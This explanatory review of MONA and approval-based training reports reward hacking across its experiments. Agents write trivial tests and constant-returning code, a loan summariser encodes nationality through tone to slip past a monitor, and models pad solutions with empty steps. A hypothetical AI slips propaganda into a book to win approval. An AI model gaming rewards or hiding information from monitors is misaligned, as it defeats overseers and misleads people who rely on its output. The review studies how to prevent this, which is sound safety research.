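In the gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to correct approval. Errors in approval for a language model are more likely to come from omissions than from noise, because whoever scores a step checks what is easy to check and leaves out the rest. Farquhar and colleagues built two tasks with incomplete approval. Each task has two steps, so training can use a horizon of one step, as in MONA, or of the whole episode, as in ordinary RL.

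### Approval that leaves out test coverage

In the programming task, called test-driven development, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. It writes ten tests for each Python problem before writing the code. A frozen copy of the same model judges the tests. Each test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. Coverage doesn't count, so ten copies of one correct test can earn full marks. The code's score is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character.

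Both training methods used the same scores. Under ordinary RL, the score for the code also reinforced the tests that came before it. Under MONA, only the judge's score reinforced the tests. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned its input unchanged. Later it switched to code that returned a constant. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent improved throughout training. Both agents tried the hack during training, so the difference was in which behavior training reinforced.

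The weights help explain why the judge had so little influence under ordinary RL. Its score counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. An agent could more than make up for losing all of the judge's score by passing two more of its ten tests, or by shortening its code by more than 50 characters. Even a judge that gave trivial tests no points might not have prevented the hack. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the step in which the agent writes its tests, so a small weight on the judge's score doesn't change which tests score best.

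Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers artificially created room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They say that without this instruction, the model would still have learned the hack under ordinary RL but would have learned nothing new under MONA.

### Approval that checks only for nationality

In the loan task, the agent summarizes an application, then reads only the summary and accepts or rejects the application. The designers want decisions that ignore the applicant's nationality. A frozen Gemini model, the monitor, checks the summary for references to nationality and subtracts up to 1 point. It doesn't check whether the summary is accurate or useful. The agent receives 1 point if its decision matches a recorded label and −1 if it doesn't.

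The researchers generated the applications so that using nationality would raise the score. They labelled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, and reversed a random 30% of the labels. They then gave one nationality to everyone labelled "accept" and another to everyone labelled "reject". Nationality therefore always predicts the label, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

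The agents again received identical feedback under both methods, and each method was run with five random seeds. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary RL agent scored higher, which should be impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both. To check what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the original label. The ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

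To test whether the hack required the two steps to work together, they also had an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary RL training, the untrained copy earned nearly as much reward as the agent. Later the agent earned much more, so it had learned to coordinate the summary with the decision. Even the early version of the hack needed the reward for the decision to reinforce the summary. A one-step horizon removes the incentive for both versions, unless approval comes from playing out the decision.

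In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The results barely changed, and the ordinary RL agent still didn't mention nationality. The researchers attribute this to the model rarely mentioning it even before training, which left little chance to discover the reward. It seems that the monitor's approval had almost no influence in this task and that the difference between the two methods came from the horizon. Even a severe bias in approval can be harmless if the agent never produces the behaviour that the bias favours.

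The experiments support the claim that a short horizon can work with very incomplete approval. They can't show how the range of workable horizons changes as approval gets worse, because neither experiment varied the amount of error in the approval, and a two-step task has no horizon between the shortest and the longest.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Language models produce longer sequences of scored steps when they solve mathematical problems. A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution, often as a probability that the step is correct. Training usually adds up these scores over the whole solution. This is the every-step form of approval with a long horizon, and it can create the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found with human trainers.

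Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on a reward for the right final answer plus the sum of the step scores. The model learned to add many short, useless steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, the useful steps scored 0.93 to 0.98 and the empty ones at the end about 0.12 to 0.20, for a total of 146.42. A right answer added only 5, which is less than the model could get from 39 empty steps at 0.13 each.

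The process reward model ranked these steps correctly, scoring the empty ones far below the useful ones. But when scores are summed across steps, adding any step that scores above zero raises the total. An agent with a one-step horizon would choose a useful step that scores 0.93 over an empty one that scores 0.13.

Part of the error may come from how Gao and colleagues labelled the training data. They had a model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can pass this test when the earlier steps are sound, because a continuation can still reach the right answer.

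On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model solved 24.90% before training and 30.58% after training on right answers alone. With the summed step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the data and then fell further. A fixed penalty per step did not reliably fix this. In tests on artificially padded solutions, repeated steps could still earn more than the penalty.

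### Changing how the scores combine

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps lose points, so extra steps can't raise the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. From any step onward, the later scores cancel:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + s₍K−1₎ = s₁.

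K is the number of steps, and the last step receives no step score. Delta therefore gives the step scores a one-step horizon, but the reward for the right answer still reinforces every step.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of the current and later steps' scores with the lowest of those scores. The horizon stays the same, because a bad step still lowers the return of the steps that led to it, but an extra step can't raise the return.

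The table compares the four methods on a solution with five useful steps that score 0.9 each, using a Clip threshold of 0.5. The figures leave out the reward for the final answer.

| How step scores combine | Five useful steps | With 100 empty steps scored 0.1 | With 100 empty steps scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 14.5 | 94.5 |
| Clip, then sum | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Delta, from the first step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
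| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

None of the three alternatives makes padding worthwhile in this example, even when the judge badly overrates it. With Delta, the step that ends the solution earns no step score, so adding one more step before stopping increases the reward slightly, much as waiting beside the hole did in the corridor. Training with Delta was nevertheless stable in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

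Delta alone brought accuracy on MATH to 30.68%, and Clip and Delta together brought it to 31.44%. The combination also beat right-answer training on nearly every measure across the other models tested. These gains over right-answer training are modest compared with the damage from the plain sum.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found a larger contrast with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on about 8,000 problems and measured its average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks, which was 39.5% before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and accuracy fell to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum score, accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked final answers. Combining the minimum with checks of the final answers to a tenth of the problems raised accuracy to 53.3%. The same checks did not prevent collapse with the sum.

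Most of the rise from 49.3% to 53.3% comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the three successful methods average between 45% and 46%. Two other base models also did best with the mixture, by 2 to 3 points. The reported accuracies come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect later deterioration. When the minimum of the step scores was the only reward, hacking returned at training step 270.

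### Biased judges without a sum

The hack that returned was an irrelevant reply such as "Thank you", or an empty one. The process reward model scores a solution from left to right, so a step's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. A polite opening contains no mistake, so it scores well even if the agent stops there. Changing how the scores are combined can't prevent this single-step hack. An overseer who approves steps in advance therefore also has to judge the decision to stop.

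Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw similar failures in two experiments that did not sum the step scores. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, a difficult American school math competition, using only scores from a process reward model. In one run, the reward was the last step's score, which rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. In the other, the reward was the lowest step score, which reached 1.0 within 100 training steps. Accuracy fell to zero because the model wrote only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

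To see what the first process reward model was rewarding, they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Both process reward models had seemed insensitive to style before training, when rewording changed most scores by less than 0.1, but training produced wording that this earlier check had not covered. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

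The labels used to train a process reward model can affect which hack appears. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training on step scores alone also led to empty or nonsensical answers. These trivial hacks disappeared when the researchers replaced the process reward model's original step labels with another model's and kept its training procedure the same.

Useful step scores may also be hard to obtain. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested model judges, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty as sources of step scores. None provided a useful learning signal on either of the paper's two datasets, at any of three model sizes.

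### Turn-level rewards for agents

When a model works as an agent, it may take many turns before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how to divide credit among these turns, describes TARL, a method in which a language model judges each turn, which is close to approval feedback. Another method takes each reward from either an automatic check or a model judge, depending on which is more reliable, and does better than either source alone.

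Several methods from 2026 instead use the final outcome to work out which turns helped. *TRACE* (2026) estimates the value of the agent's position at each tool call and credits the call with the change in value. It still relies on checking the final answer, partly because a trained process reward model's scores can drift away from correctness. *TreeHCA* (2026) branches into alternative continuations and scores a turn by how they end. *VETTA* (2026) learns separate values for whole turns and for the tokens within them. With a three-billion-parameter model, it solved 84.9% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban when rewards were sparse and 80.7% when they were frequent.

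These methods pass the final reward back to earlier turns more precisely, which is the opposite of what MONA does. The agent learns faster which turns matter when the final reward is right, but if a hack can earn that reward, better credit assignment should also make the preparatory turn easier to find and reinforce. Success on Sokoban doesn't test this danger, because the game has a clear criterion for a solved puzzle.

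### False positives and false negatives

Much recent training on mathematics and code doesn't score steps at all. A program called a verifier compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a right one. If their rates are ρ₊ and ρ₋, a right answer earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊. The difference is

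J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that when J is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't stop it. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training makes it worse. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

As in RLHF, these experiments give a single reward for a whole answer with no later turn, which makes training a one-step problem. They therefore measure the damage from errors at M = 1 and don't test the effect of changing the horizon.

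*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the kind of error mattered more than its rate. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced a model's final accuracy on a set of MATH problems only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4, so the simple theory is not reliable for every model.

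False positives also lowered performance more than false negatives did. With J fixed at 0.3, a model trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6 on programming tasks and one trained with mostly false negatives scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 for a model trained without errors. False negatives still matter in practice. In another study, correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%.

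Errors that were the same for all answers to a question did less harm than errors drawn separately for each answer. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of the groups of answers lowered validation reward by less than 2 points, whereas reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This seems to contradict the corridor results, where fixed errors did more harm. A likely reason is that a neural network learns general methods from many questions, so errors that are fixed within each question can still average out across questions. The training method also compares answers to the same question, so if all of them are right, reversing every reward leaves them tied, while reversing only one creates a false difference.

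Approval errors don't average out when the model can learn to produce the pattern that triggers them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", compared with 85.6% without the error, and stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" at the start of the answer. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger improved the reward and how often the model used it before training. The second factor may also explain why reversing the monitor's sign had so little effect in the loan task.

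Natural false positives can do less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the average share of false positives did not grow as models trained on weak sets of programming tests. In one run, however, close to half of the reward for code that passed the weak tests but failed stricter ones went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

Verifiers differ in which error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These rates can also change as the model being judged improves. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A designer who measures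 a judge's error rates only before training may therefore underestimate how often it errs later.

### Correcting known error rates

If the error rates are known, a designer can replace each reward r with

(r − ρ₊) / J.

On average, this equals the true reward if J is positive and the errors depend only on whether the answer is right. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses this error model and estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of labelled answers.

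*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied the correction to agents that operate a computer over many steps. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Training passed this one reward back through the whole sequence of clicks and keystrokes, so a false positive could reinforce every action in a failed attempt. Across benchmarks for three operating systems, training on corrected rewards raised the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agent and 5.1 points over training on the raw judgements. Sumyk and Kosovan did not compare horizons.

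For one operating system, the correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another. When episodes have equal length, this can't change which behaviour earns the most, so the improvement in that case must come from how training proceeds. The correction therefore doesn't protect against an agent that finds a final screen the judge always wrongly accepts. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, it raises the reward for that screen from 1 to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.

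## Choosing how approval is produced

Besides correcting for a judge's known error rates, a designer can change how the judge arrives at a score. An overseer can imagine what an action would lead to, ask someone else for a forecast, or wait and observe the result. Some of these methods produce errors that only make the agent less capable, and the designer can compensate with a longer horizon. Others let later rewards influence the approval, and the designer has no shorter horizon to switch to.

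### Six sources of approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Further down the list, approval depends more on what the agent achieves. They expect this to raise the measured reward and make hacks easier to learn, but they leave testing most of the methods to later work.

The example board from Camera Dropbox shows how the scores change. With box A in front of the camera, the agent can step right to continue the intended job, or push box B left to continue the hack. Both moves carry the same penalty, so a one-step agent takes whichever gets more approval.

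| Source of approval | Step right | Push box B | Does one-step training still protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts their own play | 0.97 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Overseer predicts how useful the move is to the agent | 0.97 | 0.95 | Yes, while the overseer sees why moves help |
| Prediction market that expects the hack | 1.89 | 1.91 | No |
| Overseer plays the episode out | 0.97 | 1.91 | Only against hacks the overseer wouldn't complete |
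| Agent plays it out in an accurate simulator | 1.89 | 1.91 | No |
| Full replay of ordinary RL | 1.89 | 1.91 | No |

The scores of 1.89 and 1.91 assume that the agent can already complete the hack.

In the strictest method, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of moves that would help them do it. The overseer is likely to underrate moves that only someone more skilful could use. This makes the agent less capable, but the method gives the agent no reason to prepare a hack that the overseer would never carry out.

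The overseer can instead predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. They count the model judges in their programming and loan tasks as examples. This overseer also has to guess how capable the agent is, and the guess can go out of date as training changes the agent. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make single-step hacks more likely, presumably because a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad action.

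Both methods can also reject good moves that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably have kept AlphaGo from learning its 37th move. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He recalled that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move, and that commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow the idea. He said some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, because people see the point only after looking about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program on approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Lindner liked the idea and added that a team of experts debating each move might approve of more moves.

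An overseer who wants better forecasts can delegate them to a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. But the predictor may leave out information the overseer needs. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The price would rise, and the overseer would approve of the summary without learning why it scores well.

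On the example board, two opposite forecasts can both be accurate. If traders expect the agent to sink one box, they price stepping right at 0.97 and pushing box B at 0.95, so a one-step agent steps right and sinks one box. If they expect the hack, they price the same moves at 1.89 and 1.91, so the agent pushes box B and completes the hack. The designer could not learn which forecast is safe by checking the market's record. Elsewhere in the paper, Farquhar and colleagues accept prediction markets as a source of approval, as long as approval doesn't use the actual outcome. That condition is too weak if the traders earn money by predicting a faulty reward.

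The overseer can also play the episode to the end, in a simulator or in the real environment, and use the resulting reward as approval. This rules out hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but an overseer may complete one without realizing it. For example, suppose the overseer always sinks whichever box is quickest to sink. If the agent pushes box B left, B is three moves from the hole, so the overseer sinks it first, sees that the episode is still running, and sinks A to end it, for a total of 1.91. If the agent steps right instead, A is the quickest box, and sinking it in view of the camera ends the episode with a total of 0.97. The agent therefore gets 0.94 more approval for pushing B left.

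If the agent plays the episode out in an accurate simulator, approval rewards any hack the agent can carry out there, much as ordinary RL does. Only inaccuracies in the simulator protect against this. If the simulated camera could see through boxes, sinking B would end the episode, and both moves would score 0.97. The agent would then have no reason to prefer or avoid the hack's next move. Playing out the full episode in the real environment and calculating approval from the rewards, as in ordinary RL, removes even this protection.

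### What happened when a frozen model finished the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the riskier methods in the loan task, where the decision depends only on the agent's summary of an application. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen Gemini model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained with a one-step horizon.

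Multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model accepted or rejected the application accordingly. Changing only the nationality in an application tended to change the decision, which was not the case under MONA with a model judge.

The ordinary RL agent's summaries of one loan application show how tone can carry this information. The applicant was a teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year. When the application described her as Welsh, the nationality the labels favoured, the summary called the loan relatively small. When it described her as English, the summary called the loan "still significant" and said the narrow margin needed careful consideration. Neither version mentioned nationality.

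The agent had a lot to gain from this. In a separate test, a frozen model that read the MONA agent's neutral summaries earned about half as much as the agent did when it made the decisions itself (about 0.2 compared with about 0.4). A summary that always led the frozen model to the recorded label would earn 1. The score for the first step now included the reward for the second, so cutting the horizon to one step no longer removed that reward.

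Freezing the decision maker removed one incentive, because the agent could no longer coordinate with its future self. Farquhar and colleagues compare the design to decoupled approval, a method from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). In that method, the overseer judges an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out, so an action can't gain by corrupting its own score. In the loan task, however, the frozen model still reads the agent's summary, and the agent can learn how the model reacts to it.

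Showing overseers the consequences of an action can still correct other errors. Overseers may approve of a flattering answer until they see its consequences, and Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to address this by showing raters simulated outcomes. Flattery is a single-step hack, so the proposal addresses a problem that MONA does not solve, but it makes approval depend on outcomes again. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to keep outcomes out of approval and deal with single-step hacks by improving oversight.

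### Whether imagined futures bring the incentive back

Imagining the future is also a kind of simulation, though a less exact one. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that approval based on imagined futures can create the same incentives as far-sighted training. Filan put the argument to Lindner using Ngo's example of an AI system that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer likes the imagined book, either because the propaganda persuades them or because they notice only that the book will sell. They therefore approve of the first paragraph, and one-step training reinforces the start of a plan that succeeds only once the whole book is written.

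A vaguer forecast doesn't clearly solve the problem. An overseer who can't imagine the propaganda in enough detail to be persuaded by it may also be unable to imagine what would make the book good, and then the agent would learn little from their approval.

Lindner agreed that a policy of this kind can be optimal even under one-step training. But he replied that training changes the model a little at a time, by reinforcing actions that score well, rather than jumping straight to an optimal policy. He thinks these small changes are much less likely to lead to this kind of policy. In his view, Ngo's argument starts with a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseer.

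When approval comes from the market forecasts, the effect of training depends on how the agent starts out. If it starts out sinking one box and the forecasters expect it to continue, pushing box B scores 0.02 less than stepping right, so training discourages the hack. If it starts out hacking and the forecasters correctly predict its score, pushing box B scores 0.02 more, so training preserves the hack. The MONA agent that unlearned the hack was trained with approval based on a fixed policy that never hacks, so its success doesn't show that an overseer who forecasts the agent's own behaviour could achieve the same.

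Filan also doubted that small steps are always safe. In a story he called unrealistic, an AI system that makes chemicals accidentally produces a mildly intoxicating one. The overseer imagines feeling woozy and giving it a thumbs up, takes this as a good sign, and gives it a thumbs up now. A slightly stronger version then scores slightly better, so small improvements can lead training from an accident to manipulation.

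Lindner did not object to the logic. He said the question was how often a step that looks good now also happens to prepare a hack, and he saw the story as a case of outcomes leaking into approval. He later pointed out that a forecast still gives the overseer some protection. An overseer who sees in a simulation that they will take the chemical and then approve of it might become suspicious, whereas one who has already taken it may approve.

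### Foreseeing the reward but not the means

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers base approval feedback on the hypothesis that the overseer will approve of plans that lead to desired outcomes for reasons the overseer understands. They concede that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval, but expect myopic training to leave it far fewer opportunities. Filan described a case where the hypothesis fails because the overseer foresees that a plan will score well but not that it will do so by bad means.

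Suppose three overseers judge the push of box B, each knowing more than the one before.

| What the overseer foresees | Approval for pushing box B | The one-step agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the extra reward nor the blocked camera | 0.95 | Step right |
| The extra reward only | 1.91 | Push box B |
| The extra reward and how the agent gets it | −0.09 | Step right |

The last overseer counts the second box as a loss of 1, as the designers do. The overseer who knows least and the one who knows most both steer the agent away from the hack. A designer who improves an overseer's forecasts without improving the overseer's understanding of how outcomes are achieved could therefore make the agent behave worse.

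Lindner thinks the middle case is less common than the other two. It requires someone who predicts the future very well but doesn't realize that the path is bad, and he couldn't think of many convincing examples. He hopes that a person who imagines how a plan will unfold either won't think of the hack, won't see why the preparatory step leads to a high reward, or won't consider the path a good one. He accepted prediction markets as an exception. A market might be safe if every trader reasons like the overseer, but it can fail if some traders notice the hack and bet on its reward.

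Filan suggested another exception, in which an agent might set up a company, write a program that searches for solutions, or ask another person to meet a target. The overseer can correctly predict that the target will be met without being able to foresee how. Lindner replied that the overseer has then approved in advance whatever scores well, which moves the final reward into the present step. A rule against approving such arrangements would be hard to apply because, as Filan noted, even talking with friends can count as setting up an optimizer. Lindner said he had no general solution.

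His reasoning is most convincing when the overseer pictures each step. It is weaker when the overseer relies on a track record, because people can learn that a method usually succeeds without learning how. The same is true of a computer model trained to predict success from past outcomes.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Heath added five versions of approval to the Camera Dropbox code. Three start from the exact scores, which one version leaves unchanged, one makes noisy and one deliberately misspecifies. The other two use classifiers, programs that learn from examples to estimate probabilities. Given the time step, the position and the move, one classifier estimates the probability of intended behaviour and another the probability of hacking. Approval is the first probability minus the second.

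In the fifth version, Heath also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their estimates so that, for example, events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can change which move gets more approval. Suppose the classifiers give one move a 60% chance of intended behaviour and a 30% chance of hacking, and another move 50% and 10%. The second move scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. If calibration raises the 60% to 80% and the 50% to 55%, and leaves the hacking estimates unchanged, the first move scores higher, 0.5 to 0.45.

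This kind of approval uses a hacking classifier, which someone can train only if they can recognize the hack. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for hacks that the overseer can't detect, so a success here would be little evidence of what happens when the overseer doesn't know what the hack looks like. The classifiers' score also replaced the reward from the environment, so the agent apparently earned nothing directly for a second box.

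Heath ran the experiments with PPO at horizons of 1 and 4. He trained the classifiers on 512 or 2,048 examples, and either left them uncalibrated or calibrated them with an S-shaped curve (sigmoid) or any curve that never falls (isotonic). The agents trained for 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps. None of the runs with learned approval produced strong reward hacking, but the agents mostly failed at the task.

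The best of these runs used a horizon of 1, sigmoid calibration, 512 examples and 1,536 training steps. The agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 11.9% of episodes. In the original team's data, used here for reference, MONA with noise-free approval had 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour, while ordinary RL had 91.5% hacking. These reference figures do not come from new full-length runs.

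Episodes last at most 50 moves, so the original million-step runs covered at least 20,000 episodes, while 1,536 steps cover only about 31 full-length ones. The best agent's average true return was −0.363. If its failures all ran to the time limit and earned −0.5, its successes earned about 0.65 on average, which means they took about 35 moves. The task takes five moves on the example board, so the agent may have achieved many of these successes by wandering.

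An agent this weak has little opportunity to hack. Even if it sank a second box as readily as a first, it would sink both in only about 1.4% of episodes. An ordinary RL agent stopped after 1,536 steps would probably hack very little too.

The horizons were also too short to test the upper limit. The hack takes eleven moves on the example board, and both horizons are well below that, so an agent could rarely plan the hack at either setting, regardless of the quality of the approval.

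Most configurations had only one run, and results can vary even with the same random seed. The best result came from the smaller set of examples and the middle training budget, which could easily be luck. Heath acknowledges most of these limits. He leaves open whether the short horizon kept the agent from hacking or the approval was too weak to teach it anything. Training for a million steps could help decide this, because the agent might learn the job, start to hack, or still do neither. Heath also proposes testing approval based on played-out episodes, first with the overseer's policy and then with the agent's own.

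## Choosing a training scheme that tolerates error

Approval feedback contains some error no matter how a designer produces it. Training schemes differ in which errors they can tolerate, and one that works well with careless overseers may not help with biased ones.

### A hard cut-off or a discount factor

A designer can shorten the horizon by ignoring every reward after step M or by discounting later rewards. The example board from Camera Dropbox shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose there is no approval, and the agent has just pushed box A in front of the camera. It can sink box A on its fourth move, which ends the episode, or sink box B on its fourth move while box A blocks the camera, and then sink box A on its tenth. The first box drops at the same time in both plans, so the longer plan adds only the reward for a second box and six more step penalties.

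With a hard cut-off at M = 8, the second box is out of range. Continuing after the first box would only bring the agent penalties, so it sinks box A and stops. It would do the same even if the reward for the second box were 100.

A discount factor of 0.875 also gives an average horizon of eight steps, but the second box's reward is still 0.30 after discounting, compared with 0.03 for the extra penalties, so the agent hacks. Preventing this would require a γ below about 0.45, or below about 0.16 if the reward for the second box were 100. At γ = 0.45, a box that drops on the fourth move keeps only 9% of its value, so an approval error of 0.1 can outweigh it. With the hard cut-off, that box keeps its full value and can outweigh the overseer's error.

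Discounting still protects better than a cutoff against small bonuses for idling, so a designer can combine the two by cutting off at M and discounting mildly before that point.

### Feedback that depends on how the agent behaves now

Both methods assume that a score means the same thing throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's scores for the same action change with the agent's behaviour. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. Participants scored each move on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

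The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes, it crossed the green cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third episode, every dog took the safe detour. People gave the first step of this detour an average score of +9.8 if their dog had previously crossed the green cells, −10.8 if it had taken the best route, and −18.3 if it had taken the detour all along. Scores varied widely within each group, but the group whose dog had crossed the green cells differed clearly from the other two.

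If the same person gave such scores at different stages of training, the differences between them would count as error in a repeat test, even though each score is a sensible comment on the dog's progress. A reward model trained on all the scores together would mix comments on different behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

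A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then behaving as the agent does now, and V(s) is the return from current behaviour throughout. In the corridor example, the return is 0.96 for pushing, 0.95 for waiting and 0.94 for backing away, if the agent behaves well afterwards. Waiting has an advantage of +0.01 for an agent that almost always backs away, but −0.01 once the agent has learned to push. A trainer can therefore reward a partial improvement such as waiting early in training and punish it later without contradiction.

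The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes the latest action more likely after a positive score from the trainer and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the size of the score. The agent never adds up future scores, so all the foresight has to come from the trainer.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that this converges to a local optimum if the average feedback equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. A trainer who is equally harsh about every action in a particular situation therefore does no lasting harm. Error that varies independently from one judgement to the next averages out over many small updates, but a trainer who consistently favours a bad action will still teach it. The trainer also has to guess what the agent will do next, and the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

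TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the trainer's score for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It assumes scores don't depend on the agent's progress. But trainers often praise a good action less once the agent has mastered it, which lowers the action's predicted score and can cause TAMER to unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues observed this in their robot experiments, which used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

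### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

An advantage already takes the future into account, so adding up advantages over a long horizon can go wrong. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a designer does this unknowingly. In the usual method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and a program fits a score to each step so that the stretch people preferred tends to have the higher total. Designers then treat these scores as rewards.

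This assumes that people compare only the reward collected within each stretch. Knox and colleagues describe two stretches that both earn −2. One follows the best possible route, and the other leaves the agent 4 worse off than it needed to be. They expect people to prefer the first. If people judge this way, the fitted scores approximate the advantage relative to optimal behaviour.

An exact advantage of this kind is safe at any horizon. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. In the corridor, pushing scores 0, waiting −0.01 and backing away −0.02. Whatever the values of M and γ, the highest possible total from any state is 0, and the agent can get it only by taking the best action each time.

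Learned scores lack this protection, because comparisons between stretches of equal length don't determine the scores' overall level. Adding 0.015 to every score fits the preferences just as well, but it makes pushing score 0.015 and waiting 0.005. At the edge of the hole, an agent with M = 1 still pushes. An agent with M = 2 compares 0.015 for pushing now with 0.02 for waiting and then pushing, so it waits at this step and every later one.

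Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent summing learned scores without a discount would never finish if some loop had a positive total, and would always finish if every loop had a negative one. In 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, they compared such agents with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and the agent they predicted would do better did so in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

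One correction subtracts the best score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the maximum is 0 everywhere. In the gridworlds this removed the difference between the two kinds of agent. Knox and colleagues advise against it in practice, because it could change the best policy if people do compare total reward. Including steps after the end of an episode in the training data, each with a reward of zero, brings the scores closer to the right level but doesn't fully correct them. Knox and colleagues prefer to use the scores one step at a time.

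In RLHF, developers already train models on scores for one reply at a time. This is the right way to use the scores if they are advantages, but it would need a justification if they were rewards. A designer who wants to raise the planning horizon M should first establish whether the overseer's scores are rewards or advantages.

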